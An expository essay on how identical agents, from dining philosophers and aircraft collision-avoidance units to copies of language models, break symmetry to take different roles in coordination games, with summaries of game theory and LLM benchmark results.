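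This proof gives no bound on how long it takes for someone to eat. PRISM's *Randomised Dining Philosophers* gives one due to Lynch, Saias and Segala. If every hungry philosopher gets a chance to act at least once per time unit, then someone eats within 13 units with probability at least 1/8. Applying this bound ten times gives a chance of at most about 26% that nobody has eaten after 130 units.

Lehmann and Rabin show that a hostile scheduler can starve all but one philosopher with probability 1. They therefore add a courtesy rule, under which a philosopher leaves a fork alone if the neighbour on that side is hungry and hasn't eaten since the philosopher's own last meal. With this rule, every hungry philosopher eventually eats with probability 1.

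Both methods assume that the scheduler can't foresee tosses. *Symmetric and Economical Solutions to the Mutual Exclusion Problem* considers the related task of letting only one process at a time use a resource. It shows that identical processes need randomness for this too, but some of its solutions work even against a scheduler that knows every future toss.

### One exchange of random numbers

Exchanging messages doesn't help deterministic copies because they always send the same message. If they have independent sources of randomness, each can send a random number, and the agent with the higher number takes A. Two random n-bit numbers tie with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which is about one in a thousand for 10 bits and one in a million for 20.

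Patil and colleagues proved a general version for n identical agents that must take n different jobs. If each agent generates k random bits and broadcasts them, the best possible chance of success is the probability that all their bit strings differ:

(1 − 1/2ᵏ)(1 − 2/2ᵏ) … (1 − (n − 1)/2ᵏ).

This is the same formula as in Yuan and colleagues' first bound, with 2ᵏ in place of K. Instead of picking directly from a few jobs, the agents draw from a much larger set of numbers and use those numbers to assign the jobs. Three agents that silently pick among three jobs succeed at most 2/9 of the time, or 22%. If each agent draws 10 random bits and they exchange them once, they succeed 99.7% of the time.

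No other use of the same number of bits can do better, because two copies that draw the same bits behave identically. For example, two agents could exchange one bit each and, if the bits match, each toss another coin without sharing the result to choose their jobs. They succeed 3/4 of the time, the same as the formula gives for two bits each.

Patil and colleagues also built the idea into a neural network that controls teams of identical agents. Each agent draws a random number at every step, every agent sees all the numbers, and each ignores any teammate whose number is lower than its own. In the anti-coordination game, which they call the XOR game, the trained network succeeded every time, as did a method in which the agents act in a fixed order. The other methods they tried succeeded half the time when the agents drew their actions at random, and never when each agent took its most likely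 action.

Randomness alone wasn't enough. When Patil and colleagues replaced the ranking with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, success in the XOR game fell back to 50%. This is probably because no agent sees which parts another agent has lost, so they are again choosing without communicating. The ranking also helped in a simplified version of the combat game StarCraft. With it, a team trained in one battle won 49.7% of games in a larger battle it had never seen, but it won none with dropout or without any ranking.

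The ranking does not always help. In the battle used for training, the network with the ranking won 83% of games, while the versions without it won all of them. A network trained with two agents and three actions never succeeded when it had to control three agents, and training failed to converge with five agents and five actions. The theorem shows what agents could do with their random numbers, but a network still has to learn how. In a task where agents gathered food, the version without the ranking did about as well, probably because the agents' different surroundings already distinguished them.

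### When waiting consumes the prize

Random delays waste little time if the agents don't care who goes first. But if both want the same role, each has a reason to hold out for it. The biologist John Maynard Smith studied this problem in 1974 as the war of attrition. Two contestants want one prize, both end up worse off the longer the contest lasts, and the first to give up loses.

Bulow's lecture notes on the game derive its symmetric equilibrium. Let the prize be worth v and waiting cost each contestant c per minute. In a mixed equilibrium, each contestant must be indifferent between quitting now and waiting a moment longer. Waiting a short time dt costs c·dt. If the opponent quits at rate λ, it also brings a chance λ·dt of winning v. The cost equals the expected gain when λ = c/v.

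Suppose the prize is worth 10 points and each contestant loses 1 point per minute of waiting. Each contestant then quits at a rate of 0.1 per minute, so the contest ends at a rate of 0.2 per minute and lasts five minutes on average. Each loses an average of 5 points by waiting, so together they lose 10, the full value of the prize. Each also wins half the time, which is worth an average of 5 points, so the average net gain is zero. *Evolution and the Theory of Games* (2011) also derives the result that a contestant does no better on average than by giving up immediately.

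The waste comes from the conflict of interest, not from the use of chance. If both contestants quit at a rate of 10 per minute, the contest would last three seconds on average and each would gain 4.95. But a contestant who expected the other to quit that quickly would do better to wait, just as a player in the Platonia dilemma is tempted to ignore an unlucky roll. Copies that treat their choices as a single choice can adopt the faster rate, because they know neither will hold out while the other quits.

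*Memoryless-Strategy Equilibria of a N-Player War of Attrition Game with Complete Information* (Wang, 2025) shows that an equilibrium of this type also exists for three or more contestants when there are prizes for all but one of them, as long as the weakest isn't too weak compared to the average. Equally strong copies meet this condition on strength.

Contestants who can tell themselves apart may avoid most of the loss. Nalebuff and Riley (1985) found infinitely many asymmetric equilibria in a version where the contestants have private information. Even a visible difference that doesn't affect the payoffs can support an equilibrium in which one contestant is much readier to give up than the other.

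### Copies with the same seed

All of these methods require the agents' random bits to be independent. Many programs calculate their "random" numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. Two copies with the same seed and the same information are therefore deterministic, so the impossibility proof still applies to them.

Patil and colleagues' agents share random bits by drawing them separately and then telling one another the results, whereas copies with a shared seed draw the same bits. If these copies exchange 20-bit numbers, they tie every time instead of once in a million. Longer numbers don't help, and neither does trying again, because the next numbers in the sequence are also the same. With a shared seed, two computers on a network would choose the same delay after every collision, and two contestants in a war of attrition would always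 give up at the same moment.

This can easily happen by accident. A developer may fix the seed so that a test gives the same result each time, or may duplicate a running program along with the state of its random number generator. Lehmann and Rabin noticed in 1981 that programmers generally wanted components that behaved reproducibly, because these are easier to debug, but that the philosophers in their algorithm avoid deadlock only because each behaves unpredictably.

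Giving each copy a different seed solves the problem, but whoever sets up the copies must then treat them differently. Alternatively, each machine can collect its own seed from a physical source, such as small variations in its hardware's timing.

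## Labels, conventions and outside signals

A fact or signal from outside the agents' reasoning can assign their roles without collisions or waiting, provided they all interpret it the same way. Anyone who gives two copies different random seeds is already distinguishing between them, and could just as well tell each copy what to do.

### A coin that both drivers can see

The earlier plan for Chicken, in which a public coin decides which driver goes straight and which swerves, also works without binding commitments. The drivers never crash, and each averages a payoff of 2.5.

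Neither driver gains by disobeying. A driver who is supposed to go straight expects the other to swerve, so obeying yields 4 and swerving yields 3. A driver who is supposed to swerve expects the other to go straight, so obeying yields 1 and going straight yields 0.

Arrangements like this are called correlated equilibria. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, gives the general definition. A random device picks a combination of actions, with probabilities that everyone knows, and each player receives its own part as a suggestion. The arrangement is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying while the others obey. A mixed equilibrium is the special case in which a player's suggestion reveals nothing about anyone else's.

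Signals can't make players follow an instruction they would always do better to ignore. In Aumann's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 6 and the other player gets 0. If a coin flip decided which player defected each time, both would average 3. But the player told to cooperate would defect as well, and get 1 instead of 0.

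In Chicken, private suggestions can do better than a public coin. Suppose a device picks one of three outcomes with equal probability: both drivers swerve, only the first goes straight, or only the second does. It tells each driver only their own move. Each driver's payoff is 3, 4 or 1, averaging 2.67. A driver who is told to swerve thinks the other is equally likely to swerve or go straight, so either action has an expected payoff of 2 and disobeying gains nothing. This works only if the suggestions stay private, because a driver who learned that both had been told to swerve would go straight.

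A public coin can be worse than separate coins. Aumann's game of Chicken has payoffs of 7, 6, 2 and 0 instead of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Players in his game average 4.5 with the public coin, 4.67 in the mixed equilibrium, where each flips a separate coin, and 5 with the private device.

Private suggestions also help copies that can't use the public coin because they don't know which of them is first. A private message to go straight gives one copy information that the other lacks. In the anti-coordination game, a device that sends one copy the suggestion A and the other the suggestion B gets them a payoff of 1 every time. The device breaks the symmetry for them, which requires it to be able to address the copies separately.

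### Mediators

Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025) argue in *Position* that mediators should guide the people who design and deploy AI agents. A mediator here is an outside party that changes what the players know, what they may do or what they are paid.

In one example, two firms must each choose a format in which their negotiating agents will communicate. The first firm prefers ordinary language and the second prefers structured messages. Their respective payoffs are 5 and 3 if both choose ordinary language, 3 and 5 if both choose structured messages, and −2 each if they choose differently. In the mixed equilibrium, each firm averages 11/12. If a mediator tosses a fair coin and recommends the same format to both, each averages 4 and neither gains by ignoring the recommendation.

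A mediator could also promise the first firm a bonus of 6 if it chooses language and the second chooses structure. Language is then better for the first firm whatever the second does, so the second chooses language too, and the mediator never has to pay. This would also work in the anti-coordination game. If the mediator promises agent 1 a bonus of 2 when both agents play A, then A is always better for agent 1, and agent 2's best response is B. But the copies would still have to know which of them is agent 1.

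The coin toss gives both firms the same expected payoff, whereas the promised bonus always leaves the first firm with 5 and the second with 3. Madmon and Tennenholtz accept that mediation can help one party at another's expense. In a different example, banning a market-price tool raises two firms' combined payoff from 7.80 to 8.47 but lowers one firm's payoff from 3.90 to 3.85. They suggest requiring, as one safeguard, that nobody end up worse off. They concede that some interventions do more harm than good, and that payments are practical only where somebody can enforce them, such as on a platform that already charges its users.

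### Owners and intruders

Agents may not need a mediator if their situations differ in a way they can all observe. They can use the difference to decide who takes which role, even if it has no effect on the payoffs.

In 1976, the biologists John Maynard Smith and Geoffrey Parker analysed animal contests in these terms. Suppose two animals play Chicken over a patch of ground, and one was there first. If both follow the rule "go straight if you are the owner and swerve if you are the intruder", neither gains by breaking it, for the same reasons as with the public coin. The owner doesn't have to be stronger or value the ground more. If each animal is the owner half the time, each gets an average payoff of 2.5.

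The opposite rule, under which owners give way, is equally stable in this simple model. For either rule to work, both animals must follow it and agree about who the owner is. The biologist Nicholas Davies reported in 1978 that male speckled wood butterflies occupying a patch of sunlight quickly won against males that flew into it. When he arranged for two males to occupy the same patch without noticing each other, their eventual contest lasted much longer, apparently because each behaved as the owner. Later researchers suggested that occupants win because the sun has warmed them, in which case ownership isn't just a label.

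An ownership rule is unfair to an agent that always arrives second, because that agent gets a payoff of 1 every time. The rule also gives agents a reason to hurry, much as the chance to make a binding move does.

### Numbered forks

Labels can also belong to the things that agents compete for. In the dining philosophers problem, the forks can be numbered 1 to 5 around the table, with every philosopher picking up the lower-numbered of the two nearest forks first. Four philosophers then reach to the same side first, but the one between forks 5 and 1 reaches to the other side. The numbering makes one philosopher act differently even though all five follow the same rule.

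This ordering rules out deadlock. Whoever holds the highest-numbered fork in use either has two forks and can eat, or is waiting for a higher-numbered fork, which must be free. Programmers use the same method when several programs need the same files or database records.

Numbering the forks can make some philosophers wait longer than others. If all five get hungry at once, the one with forks 4 and 5 may eat first while the others wait in a chain, each for the next to finish, so the last waits through four meals. The rule also doesn't determine which of the two philosophers who reach for fork 1 first will get it, so that is left to the table itself.

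### Aircraft that choose the same manoeuvre

Two aircraft on a collision course face an anti-coordination problem, since it is usually safest for one to go up and the other down. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilots which way to go. According to slides from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, the current type, TCAS II, has been mandatory in US airspace since 1994 for civilian turbine-engined aircraft carrying more than 30 passengers.

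The FAA's *Introduction to TCAS II* (2011), a booklet on the aviation-safety site SKYbrary, sets out how two TCAS units choose their directions:

1. Before choosing, each unit checks whether it has received a message about the other's choice.
2. If it has, it chooses the opposite direction. There is an exception in version 7.0 and later, which can apply when the other unit has chosen a direction that takes its aircraft through the first one's altitude.
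3. If it has received no message, it chooses from the aircraft's positions and movements, as it would if the other had no TCAS. It then sends a message that restricts the other to the opposite direction.
4. If both units have chosen the same direction, the one with the higher Mode S address reverses its choice.

A Mode S address identifies an aircraft's transponder, the radio that answers signals from radar and other aircraft. The address is rarely needed to settle the initial choice, because one unit usually detects the threat slightly earlier and the other responds to its message. If the aircraft's movements later make the original choices unsafe, the unit with the lower address can reverse its direction, and the other has to reverse too. This can happen only once in an encounter.

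Pilots care about avoiding a collision, not about who climbs, so nobody has much reason to want a particular address. In Chicken, a fixed order of addresses would give the same driver a payoff of 4 every time, so owners would compete for the favoured addresses. Copies free to choose their own addresses would all choose the same one, unless they chose at random.

Even a good tie-breaker fails if some people follow a different one. In 2002, two aircraft collided near Überlingen in Germany, and all 71 people on board died. TCAS, the automatic collision-avoidance system on both aircraft, had told one crew to descend and the other to climb. The first crew obeyed, but the second followed an air traffic controller, who had told them to descend.

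### Options that stand out

People who have no rule to follow sometimes coordinate by choosing whatever stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling described such options in 1960, and they are now called focal points or Schelling points. Two people who must name the same number from 1 to 100 often choose 1, 50 or 100, although any other number would work just as well if both chose it. An option can stand out because it is the worst, as long as both people notice it and expect each other to notice it.

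In *Rationality and Salience*, Gilbert (1989) accepts that people can coordinate by choosing the option that stands out, but denies that this follows from their rationality. In her example, a kidnapper puts Sally and Joe in separate cells with four coloured buttons each. They go free if they press the same colour and die otherwise. Both hear a radio report about a party at which everything is red, so red stands out for both, and both know it. Sally should press red if Joe will. But when she tries to work out what Joe will do, she finds that he is trying to work out what she will do, so this reasoning leads neither of them to red.

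The philosopher Jane Heal argued that choosing the option that stands out is rational because it is the only or most reliable way to coordinate. Gilbert replies that any other colour would work equally well if both chose it. She also imagines a radio report that Sally and Joe have a phobia of red and would never choose it. Red would then stand out more than ever, but precisely because neither would press it.

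Gilbert's argument doesn't apply if Sally has reason to believe that people tend to choose what stands out. She could then expect Joe to press red, and would have a good reason to press it too. But that reason would depend on her belief about people, which doesn't follow from game theory's usual assumptions. In *Rationality, coordination, and convention* (1990), Gilbert extends the objection to precedents and suggests that rational agents may need something like an agreement.

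Schönherr (2021), in *Salience reasoning in coordination games*, argues that thinking about the other player's reasoning can undermine a focal point. Suppose a man and a woman have always had lunch together at the same restaurant. He predicts that she will go there again because of the precedent. But if she is also trying to predict him, her choice depends on where she expects him to go, and no longer directly on the precedent. Schönherr compares this to seeing a chair that looks red and then learning that a red light is shining on it. He concludes that players may rely on precedent only while they suspend judgement about each other's reasoning.

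Gilbert shows that rationality doesn't single out a colour, but exact copies, which know that they reason alike, need only a procedure that does. They can then coordinate without first predicting each other. If their procedure picks red whenever red stands out, both press red. Picking the colour whose name comes first alphabetically would work equally well. *Is Selecting By Salience Rational?*, an online essay, asks whether focal points are useless to perfectly rational agents that know they agree on what stands out.

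A focal point that gives everyone the same answer is harmful when the agents have to act differently. Gilbert's other main example is a telephone call that gets cut off. One person should call back and the other should wait, so it doesn't help if "call back" stands out to both. They need a rule based on a difference between them, such as "the original caller calls back".

### What stands out to a language model

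In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) define focal points formally and test more than 20 models. They give each player a salience function, which scores each equilibrium by how much it stands out, and define the focal point as the equilibrium with the highest score. Two players with the same function can favour different equilibria only if the top scores are exactly tied, and adding the same small random amounts to both players' scores breaks such ties. Players with different functions may favour different equilibria, leaving no common focal point.

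Players with different functions can still coordinate if they agree on which option has no counterpart. Suppose five objects stand in a row, and the players don't know whether they are looking from the same side. One player's first object may be the other's fifth, and the second may be the other's fourth. The middle object is third for both, so they can choose it.

Aharon and colleagues gave language models questions that other researchers had put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They asked the models to pick an option, to guess what a partner would pick, or to coordinate with a partner. The score is the probability that two randomly chosen answers match, multiplied by the number of options, so choosing at random scores about 1.

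On the Amsterdam questions, people scored 1.12 when they simply picked an answer and 1.85 when they tried to coordinate. Three Llama models together scored 2.02 and 2.24. Much of the models' agreement therefore existed before they tried to coordinate, which suggests that they matched mainly because they were alike. We would expect near-copies to succeed this way, and the same likeness would make them fail if the task required them to differ.

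Models and people often disagreed about what stands out. Asked to choose among 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people mostly chose 2000 when guessing, while many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. Given Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people trying to match each other chose Florida, while the models tended to take whichever option came first. When Aharon and colleagues told them to choose the option most unlike the others, the models almost always chose Ontario, the only one outside the United States.

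Longer reasoning didn't reliably help. One model often wrote elaborate arguments and then chose the first option in a shuffled list, which helps copies coordinate only when they see the list in the same order. Models benefited more from being asked to choose like a person from the city, although this didn't lead them to pick Florida.

Aharon and colleagues report that models from one family coordinate better than a mixed group. For Nottingham, however, they write that people still did better than each family at both guessing and coordinating, which is inconsistent with a table that lists 2.50 for the Llama models and 2.18 for people on coordinating.

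In another of their tests, two players, blue and orange, compete for disks on a board. Each player assigns every disk to one of the two. If they agree, the named player receives the disk's value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of it. Two players who each claim every disk score a combined −41.6 over the whole set of games. People playing with people scored 51.5, and a language model playing with people scored about 61. The model played much like a simple strategy that gives each disk to the nearer player.

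Only one player can have each disk, so the players must take different roles. Their names turn this into a matching problem, because they succeed when both write down the same name.

### Agents that ignore arbitrary labels

Labels are less useful to agents trained by different people. In self-play, a program learns by playing with itself and can settle on any convention that works. Cross-play pairs it with a program from a separate training run, which may have settled on another convention. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, give the example of robots that meet head-on and can swerve left, swerve right or slow down. Each training run teaches its robots to swerve either left or right, so robots from different runs crash half the time.

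*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) proposes a training method that discourages arbitrary conventions. In its example, two players each pull one of ten levers. They get 1 if they pull the same one of the first nine, 0.9 if they both pull the tenth, and nothing if they pull different levers. Players trained together by self-play settle on one of the nine and get 1. But players from separate training runs have no reason to settle on the same lever, so they match only about one time in nine when paired.

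In Other-Play, the program trains with a copy of itself whose labels have been shuffled. The shuffle can exchange any labels that the rules treat alike, such as those of the nine equal levers, but it can't move the tenth. A program that favours one of the nine therefore usually fails to match its partner's choice, so it learns to pull the tenth lever and gets 0.9 every time. This resembles choosing red in Tewolde and colleagues' colour game, because the best option in both is the one that relabelling can't change.

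Hu and colleagues also tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and give a limited number of hints. The five colours are interchangeable, and the maximum score is 25. Programs trained by ordinary self-play averaged 23.97 with their training partners but only 2.52 in cross-play. Other-Play raised the cross-play score to 15.32. When the programs also learned to predict which cards were playable, cross-play averaged 17.65 without Other-Play and 22.07 with it. Hu and colleagues also tried level-k reasoning, which produced poor cross-play scores.

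In a small trial, 20 members of a board-game club each played one game with an Other-Play program and one with a self-play program, averaging 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second. However, *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) notes that programs trained to avoid arbitrary conventions, as Other-Play programs are, fail to coordinate with partners that use them.

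Treutlein and colleagues found that Other-Play can leave a choice of convention open. They study the "label-free coordination problem", in which each designer receives the same game with randomly renamed parts and trains an agent separately. Suppose two agents choose between two levers in each of two rounds. In each round they get 1 if they match and −1 if they don't, and they see the first result before the second round. They have to choose at random in the first round. If they match, they can match again by both repeating their choices or both switching.

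If both agents repeat or both switch, they earn 0.5 on average, and Other-Play rates the two plans equally. If one repeats and the other switches, the average is −0.5. This is the difficulty that Goyal and Janssen raised about precedents.

Treutlein and colleagues use a shared tie-breaking function to help separately trained agents coordinate. Each designer trains up to 32 agents and picks the one with the highest score under that function. The function is a neural network with a fixed random seed, and it describes each game without the arbitrary names. Agents chosen this way did nearly as well together as the theory allows.

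They prove that this method is optimal for the problem as stated, but they don't find it satisfying. The goal was to find agents that coordinate without arbitrary agreements, and a random network with an agreed seed is one. They would rather let designers share general ideas but not seeds, parameters or code. That restriction makes no sense for exact copies, which already share all of these.

### Agreeing on the tie-breaker

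Agents have to agree on how to use any tie-breaker, which is another coordination problem. This problem is serious for strangers. If the two taxis know which of them is further north, but each randomly picks a rule for using that fact, they collide half the time, as often as if they had ignored their positions and tossed separate coins.

Strangers therefore need a rule already settled by something such as a regulator, a history of successful encounters or a shared way of seeing the options. TCAS works because manufacturers build the same rule into every unit. If some units instead made the aircraft with the lower address reverse, two aircraft that had both chosen to climb could both reverse and descend.

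Copies have an advantage in choosing a rule because they must all choose the same one, which is easy when they run the same procedure. They don't need a good reason to prefer "lower number takes A" to "higher number takes A", as long as their procedure always picks the same one. The agents can even draw the numbers at random and exchange them.

Identical agents can use a shared rule to choose different actions only if something distinguishes them and they describe that difference in the same terms. Words like "I" and "the other agent" don't distinguish them, because each copy uses "I" for itself. A rule such as "I take A and the other agent takes B" makes both take A. The copies need names that mean the same thing to both, and each has to know its own. If a developer accidentally tells each copy in its prompt that it is agent 1, both will follow the rule correctly and choose the same option.

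## What copies of language models do in these games

Teams of language-model agents usually have names or roles and separate random bits, so they seldom meet every condition of the proof that identical agents can't take different parts. They often collide anyway. In some cases nothing useful distinguishes the agents, so better reasoning can't reliably separate them. In others the agents fail to use a difference that exists, which a better prompt or model might fix.

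### One word of difference

An experiment can tell these causes apart by varying the agents' descriptions and their reasoning separately. Yuan and colleagues did this with the pairs of agents that have ten steps to clear eight targets. Some pairs had identical descriptions, and in others one agent was "Leader" and the other "Follower". Some pairs had an ordinary prompt, and others followed a method that Yuan and colleagues call Theory of Scene. In this method, each agent first works out whether its role already gives it a share of the work and whether each target needs one agent or both. The agents go together to a target that needs both. If each target needs only one agent, the agents put the targets in a natural order, such as alphabetical, and divide them by role.

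These are the success rates at temperature 0 when each target needs exactly one agent (the rates for the ordinary prompt come from only one of three test scenarios):

| | Identical descriptions | "Leader" and "Follower" |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary prompt** | 0% | 0% |
| **Theory of Scene** | 0.7% | 100% |

Neither the labels nor the method was enough alone. The impossibility proof applied to agents that followed the method but had identical descriptions. It did not apply to labelled agents with the ordinary prompt, but the word "Leader" does not determine which targets the leader should take. These agents tended to pick the same conspicuous target and, after colliding, to change their choice in the same way.

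The labels "A0" and "A1" worked almost as well as "Leader" and "Follower", with success rates of 92.7% at temperature 0 and 99.3% at 0.7. Theory of Scene gave the agents most of a convention, which they only had to apply to the scene in front of them.

Yuan and colleagues also tested an accidental difference between agents by showing one of them the list of targets in reverse order. With ordinary reasoning at temperature 0.7, success at dividing the targets rose from 40.7% to 94.7%, and success at meeting on the same target fell from 96.7% to 0%. Each agent evidently started near the top of its own list. Agents using Theory of Scene still succeeded in 99.3% of episodes that required dividing the targets and 93.3% of those that required meeting, mostly because they could sort the names themselves to recover a common order.

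### Five philosophers at one table

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests language models on the dining philosophers problem. Five instances of one model play the philosophers. At each step, every philosopher chooses to grab the left or right fork, release its forks, or wait. A philosopher who gets both forks eats and then automatically releases them. If two philosophers grab the same fork at once, the lower-numbered one gets it.

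An episode lasts up to 30 steps. It counts as a deadlock as soon as the philosophers hold all five forks and none has two, even though they could still put a fork down. It also counts as a deadlock if time runs out before everyone has eaten enough. Hasan and BusiReddyGari ran 20 or 30 episodes of each kind, and compared the models with a program that picks actions at random:

| | Deadlock, all acting at once | Meals per step, all acting at once | Deadlock, acting one at a time |
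|---|---|---|---|
| **Random choice** | 13.3% | 0.30 | 0% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 25% | 0.45 | 0% |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 55% | 0.46 | 60% |
| **Grok 4.1** | 70% | 0.44 | 25% |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | 76.7% | 0.27 | 0% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 90% | 0.15 | 0% |

The samples are small, and the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2's deadlock rate runs from 11% to 47%, so the model may be no worse than random choice at avoiding deadlock. Deadlock rates also don't measure how much the philosophers ate. Those run by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 or Grok 4.1 ate more per step than philosophers that chose at random. All five models date from 2025.

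When the philosophers act one at a time, each can see what the others have done. Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 still failed often, though not because of circular grabbing. In Claude's failed episodes, its philosophers alternated between waiting and grabbing to no effect until time ran out. They chose to wait about 36% of the time, compared with 11% for Gemini in its successful episodes. Hasan and BusiReddyGari attribute this to a habit of waiting. Symmetry is a poor explanation, because the order of moves had already broken it.

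They then tried to fix the simultaneous version for Gemini, which had done worst:

| Change | Deadlock | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 90% | 0.15 |
| **Prompt with no stated goal** | 100% | 0 |
| **One round of messages before acting** | 86.7% | 0.14 |
| **Three rounds of messages** | 0% | 0.56 |
| **Five rounds of messages** | 5% | 0.53 |
| **Advice to wait now and then** | 0% | 0.28 |
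| **Instruction to predict the neighbours** | 5% | 0.59 |
| **Ordering rule** | 0% | 0.73 |

Under the ordering rule, even-numbered philosophers reach for the right fork first and odd-numbered ones for the left. The meal rate was the same in all 20 episodes, which suggests that every copy followed the rule exactly.

That result also helps to explain the original failures. The ordinary prompt gave each philosopher its name, and the names evidently let the model work out who was odd and who was even. Gemini's philosophers also had separate random bits. They could have avoided most of the deadlocks, so their 90% failure rate came mainly from not using the differences they had.

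The same is true of the single round of messages. The philosophers could have ranked themselves by exchanging random numbers once, but they evidently didn't do so. With three rounds, they could respond to one another's plans before acting, and they did what they had announced 76.2% of the time. Giving them a memory of the last three or five steps made no detectable difference.

Philosophers told to predict their neighbours deadlocked in only one of 20 episodes, but the same prompt also told them to avoid conflict "even if your neighbors act on similar reasoning" and to consider waiting if everyone was likely to grab. Advice to wait occasionally, with no instruction to predict, eliminated deadlock. Hasan and BusiReddyGari didn't test prediction without the other advice, so waiting, rather than prediction, may have prevented most of the deadlocks.

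Gemini deadlocked in 90% of episodes with five philosophers but only 10% with ten. Hasan and BusiReddyGari explain that a larger group is less likely to form a full circle of one-fork holders by accident. This is probably only part of the explanation. If the deadlocks come from everyone grabbing on the same side in the first step, and each philosopher independently does so with the same probability, then a 90% deadlock rate with five implies 81% with ten (the author's own calculation). The model probably also behaved differently when the prompt described a larger table.

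### Thirteen models that know they face themselves

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied single-round games in which players exchanged no messages. They told each instance that the other player was running the same model, showed it the payoff table and asked it to maximize its own payoff. Each instance replied with a probability for each action. The games had between two and ten actions, and pairs of instances played each game 12 to 30 times.

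A pair scores 1 for the best possible joint result, 0 for matching the worst symmetric equilibrium, and −1 for the worst possible joint result.

Two of the thirteen models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, run on their developers' servers. The other eleven were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and had 1 to 14 billion parameters. The gap between the two groups was large in anti-coordination games. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86, while several open-weight models, including Gemma 3 12B, scored below −0.5. If both copies always name a single action, a score of −0.5 means that they collide three times out of four, compared with half the time if each flipped a fair coin.

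GPT-5.6 Luna may have scored so well because something in the prompts distinguished the two copies, but Sinishaw and colleagues' account is unclear on this point. They write that they queried the two instances "as Players 1 and 2", yet they later attribute the collisions to the lack of a player index.

The scores help to show whether something told the instances apart. Suppose that any two different actions pay 1 and a collision pays 0. The scoring counts these outcomes as 1 and −1, however many actions there are. Copies that each pick one of k actions at random then average 1 − 2/k, which is 0 for two actions, 0.8 for ten, and about 0.57 across all the sizes from two to ten. By the author's calculation, indistinguishable copies can't average more than this, so a score of 0.86 implies that something distinguished the instances. It may have been a player number, or each instance's place as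 the row or column player in the table.

If so, the open-weight models probably had the same information and collided because they used it poorly. Larger open-weight models did not consistently do better than smaller ones, so size didn't explain the differences.

Most models did better in games that reward acting alike. Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B scored between 0.7 and 0.9 in the stag hunt, where both players do best if both take a risky action, but a safe action guarantees less. Most open-weight models scored between 0.2 and 0.65 in the prisoner's dilemma, so they cooperated fairly often. Copies that followed Hofstadter's argument would cooperate, but models may also cooperate because their training favours it. Every instance was told about its partner, so the experiment can't show how much that knowledge mattered.

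Sinishaw and colleagues also tested the open-weight models in games between teams of two or three copies. Most models scored below 0 in almost every kind of game once each agent had three actions. An agent with one partner has to consider only one other agent's choice, but an agent in a team has to consider how several teammates might split among the actions.

### Does predicting a copy help?

Yuan and colleagues tested prediction more directly. Besides the ordinary prompt and Theory of Scene, they used a prompt that told each agent to predict its partner's next target, respond to that prediction, and correct its beliefs when the prediction was wrong. Every agent had the label "Leader" or "Follower", and the temperature was 0.7.

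With Qwen3.5-35B, the main model tested, prediction raised the success rate from 40.7% to 72.7% when agents had to divide targets, but lowered it from 96.7% to 86.7% when they had to meet. Across these two tasks and episodes that mixed both kinds of target, success averaged 64.7% with the ordinary prompt, 71.1% with prediction and 99.6% with Theory of Scene.

Prediction helped the agents divide the targets, even though they predicted their partner's choice correctly only about 30% of the time and past moves didn't improve their accuracy. An agent that expects its partner at one target goes to another, which is often enough to separate them. Yuan and colleagues think that prediction sometimes split the agents because each resolved ties between equally obvious targets in its own way. When the agents had to meet, their predictions were right more than 90% of the time, but they had little need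 to predict because the ordinary prompt already led both to the same target.

The pattern depends on the model, however:

| Model | Dividing, ordinary | Dividing, predicting | Meeting, ordinary | Meeting, predicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3.5-35B** | 40.7% | 72.7% | 96.7% | 86.7% |
| **Gemma-4-26B** | 48.7% | 66.7% | 100% | 100% |
| **Qwen3.5-9B** | 45.3% | 60.0% | 70.7% | 71.3% |
| **GPT-OSS-20B** | 92.7% | 86.7% | 83.3% | 93.3% |

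Prediction made copies worse at meeting on only one of the four models. On GPT-OSS-20B, it made them slightly worse at dividing and better at meeting. So these results don't show that prediction generally helps copies to separate and stops them from meeting. Theory of Scene was more consistent, with at least 98% success at both tasks on every model.

To check whether the agents that predicted each other had misunderstood what each target required, Yuan and colleagues added Theory of Scene's instructions for working this out to the prediction prompt. On the main model, success at dividing rose to 91.3%, but success at meeting fell further, to 68.7%. The agents now knew that they had to meet, but each still chose its target by responding to a private prediction, and the two predictions didn't always agree.

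Yuan and colleagues also tested a pairing that resembles level-k reasoning, in which agents at the same level collide and agents one level apart succeed. One agent reasoned in the ordinary way, and the other predicted its partner. They divided the targets successfully in 97.3% of episodes, compared with 72.7% for two predictors. When the two agents exchanged labels, the rate was only 74.0%, so the benefit of reasoning differently depended on which agent did the predicting.

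### A signal without information

Agents can also fail to coordinate when the task gives them different roles from the start. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* includes a game called Cat & Dog, in which a wall separates two players, Alice and Bob, who receive the same payoff. Alice sees a cat or a dog. She can turn on a light on Bob's side, leave it off, remove the wall for a deduction of 5, or end the game for a payoff of 1. Bob then guesses the animal or opts out for a payoff of 0.5. A correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 10.

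If the players agree whether "on" means cat or dog, they can earn 10 every time. Without an agreement, they do better to remove the wall, which guarantees a total of 5. By the author's calculation, signalling is better only if Bob will understand the signal more than 75% of the time.

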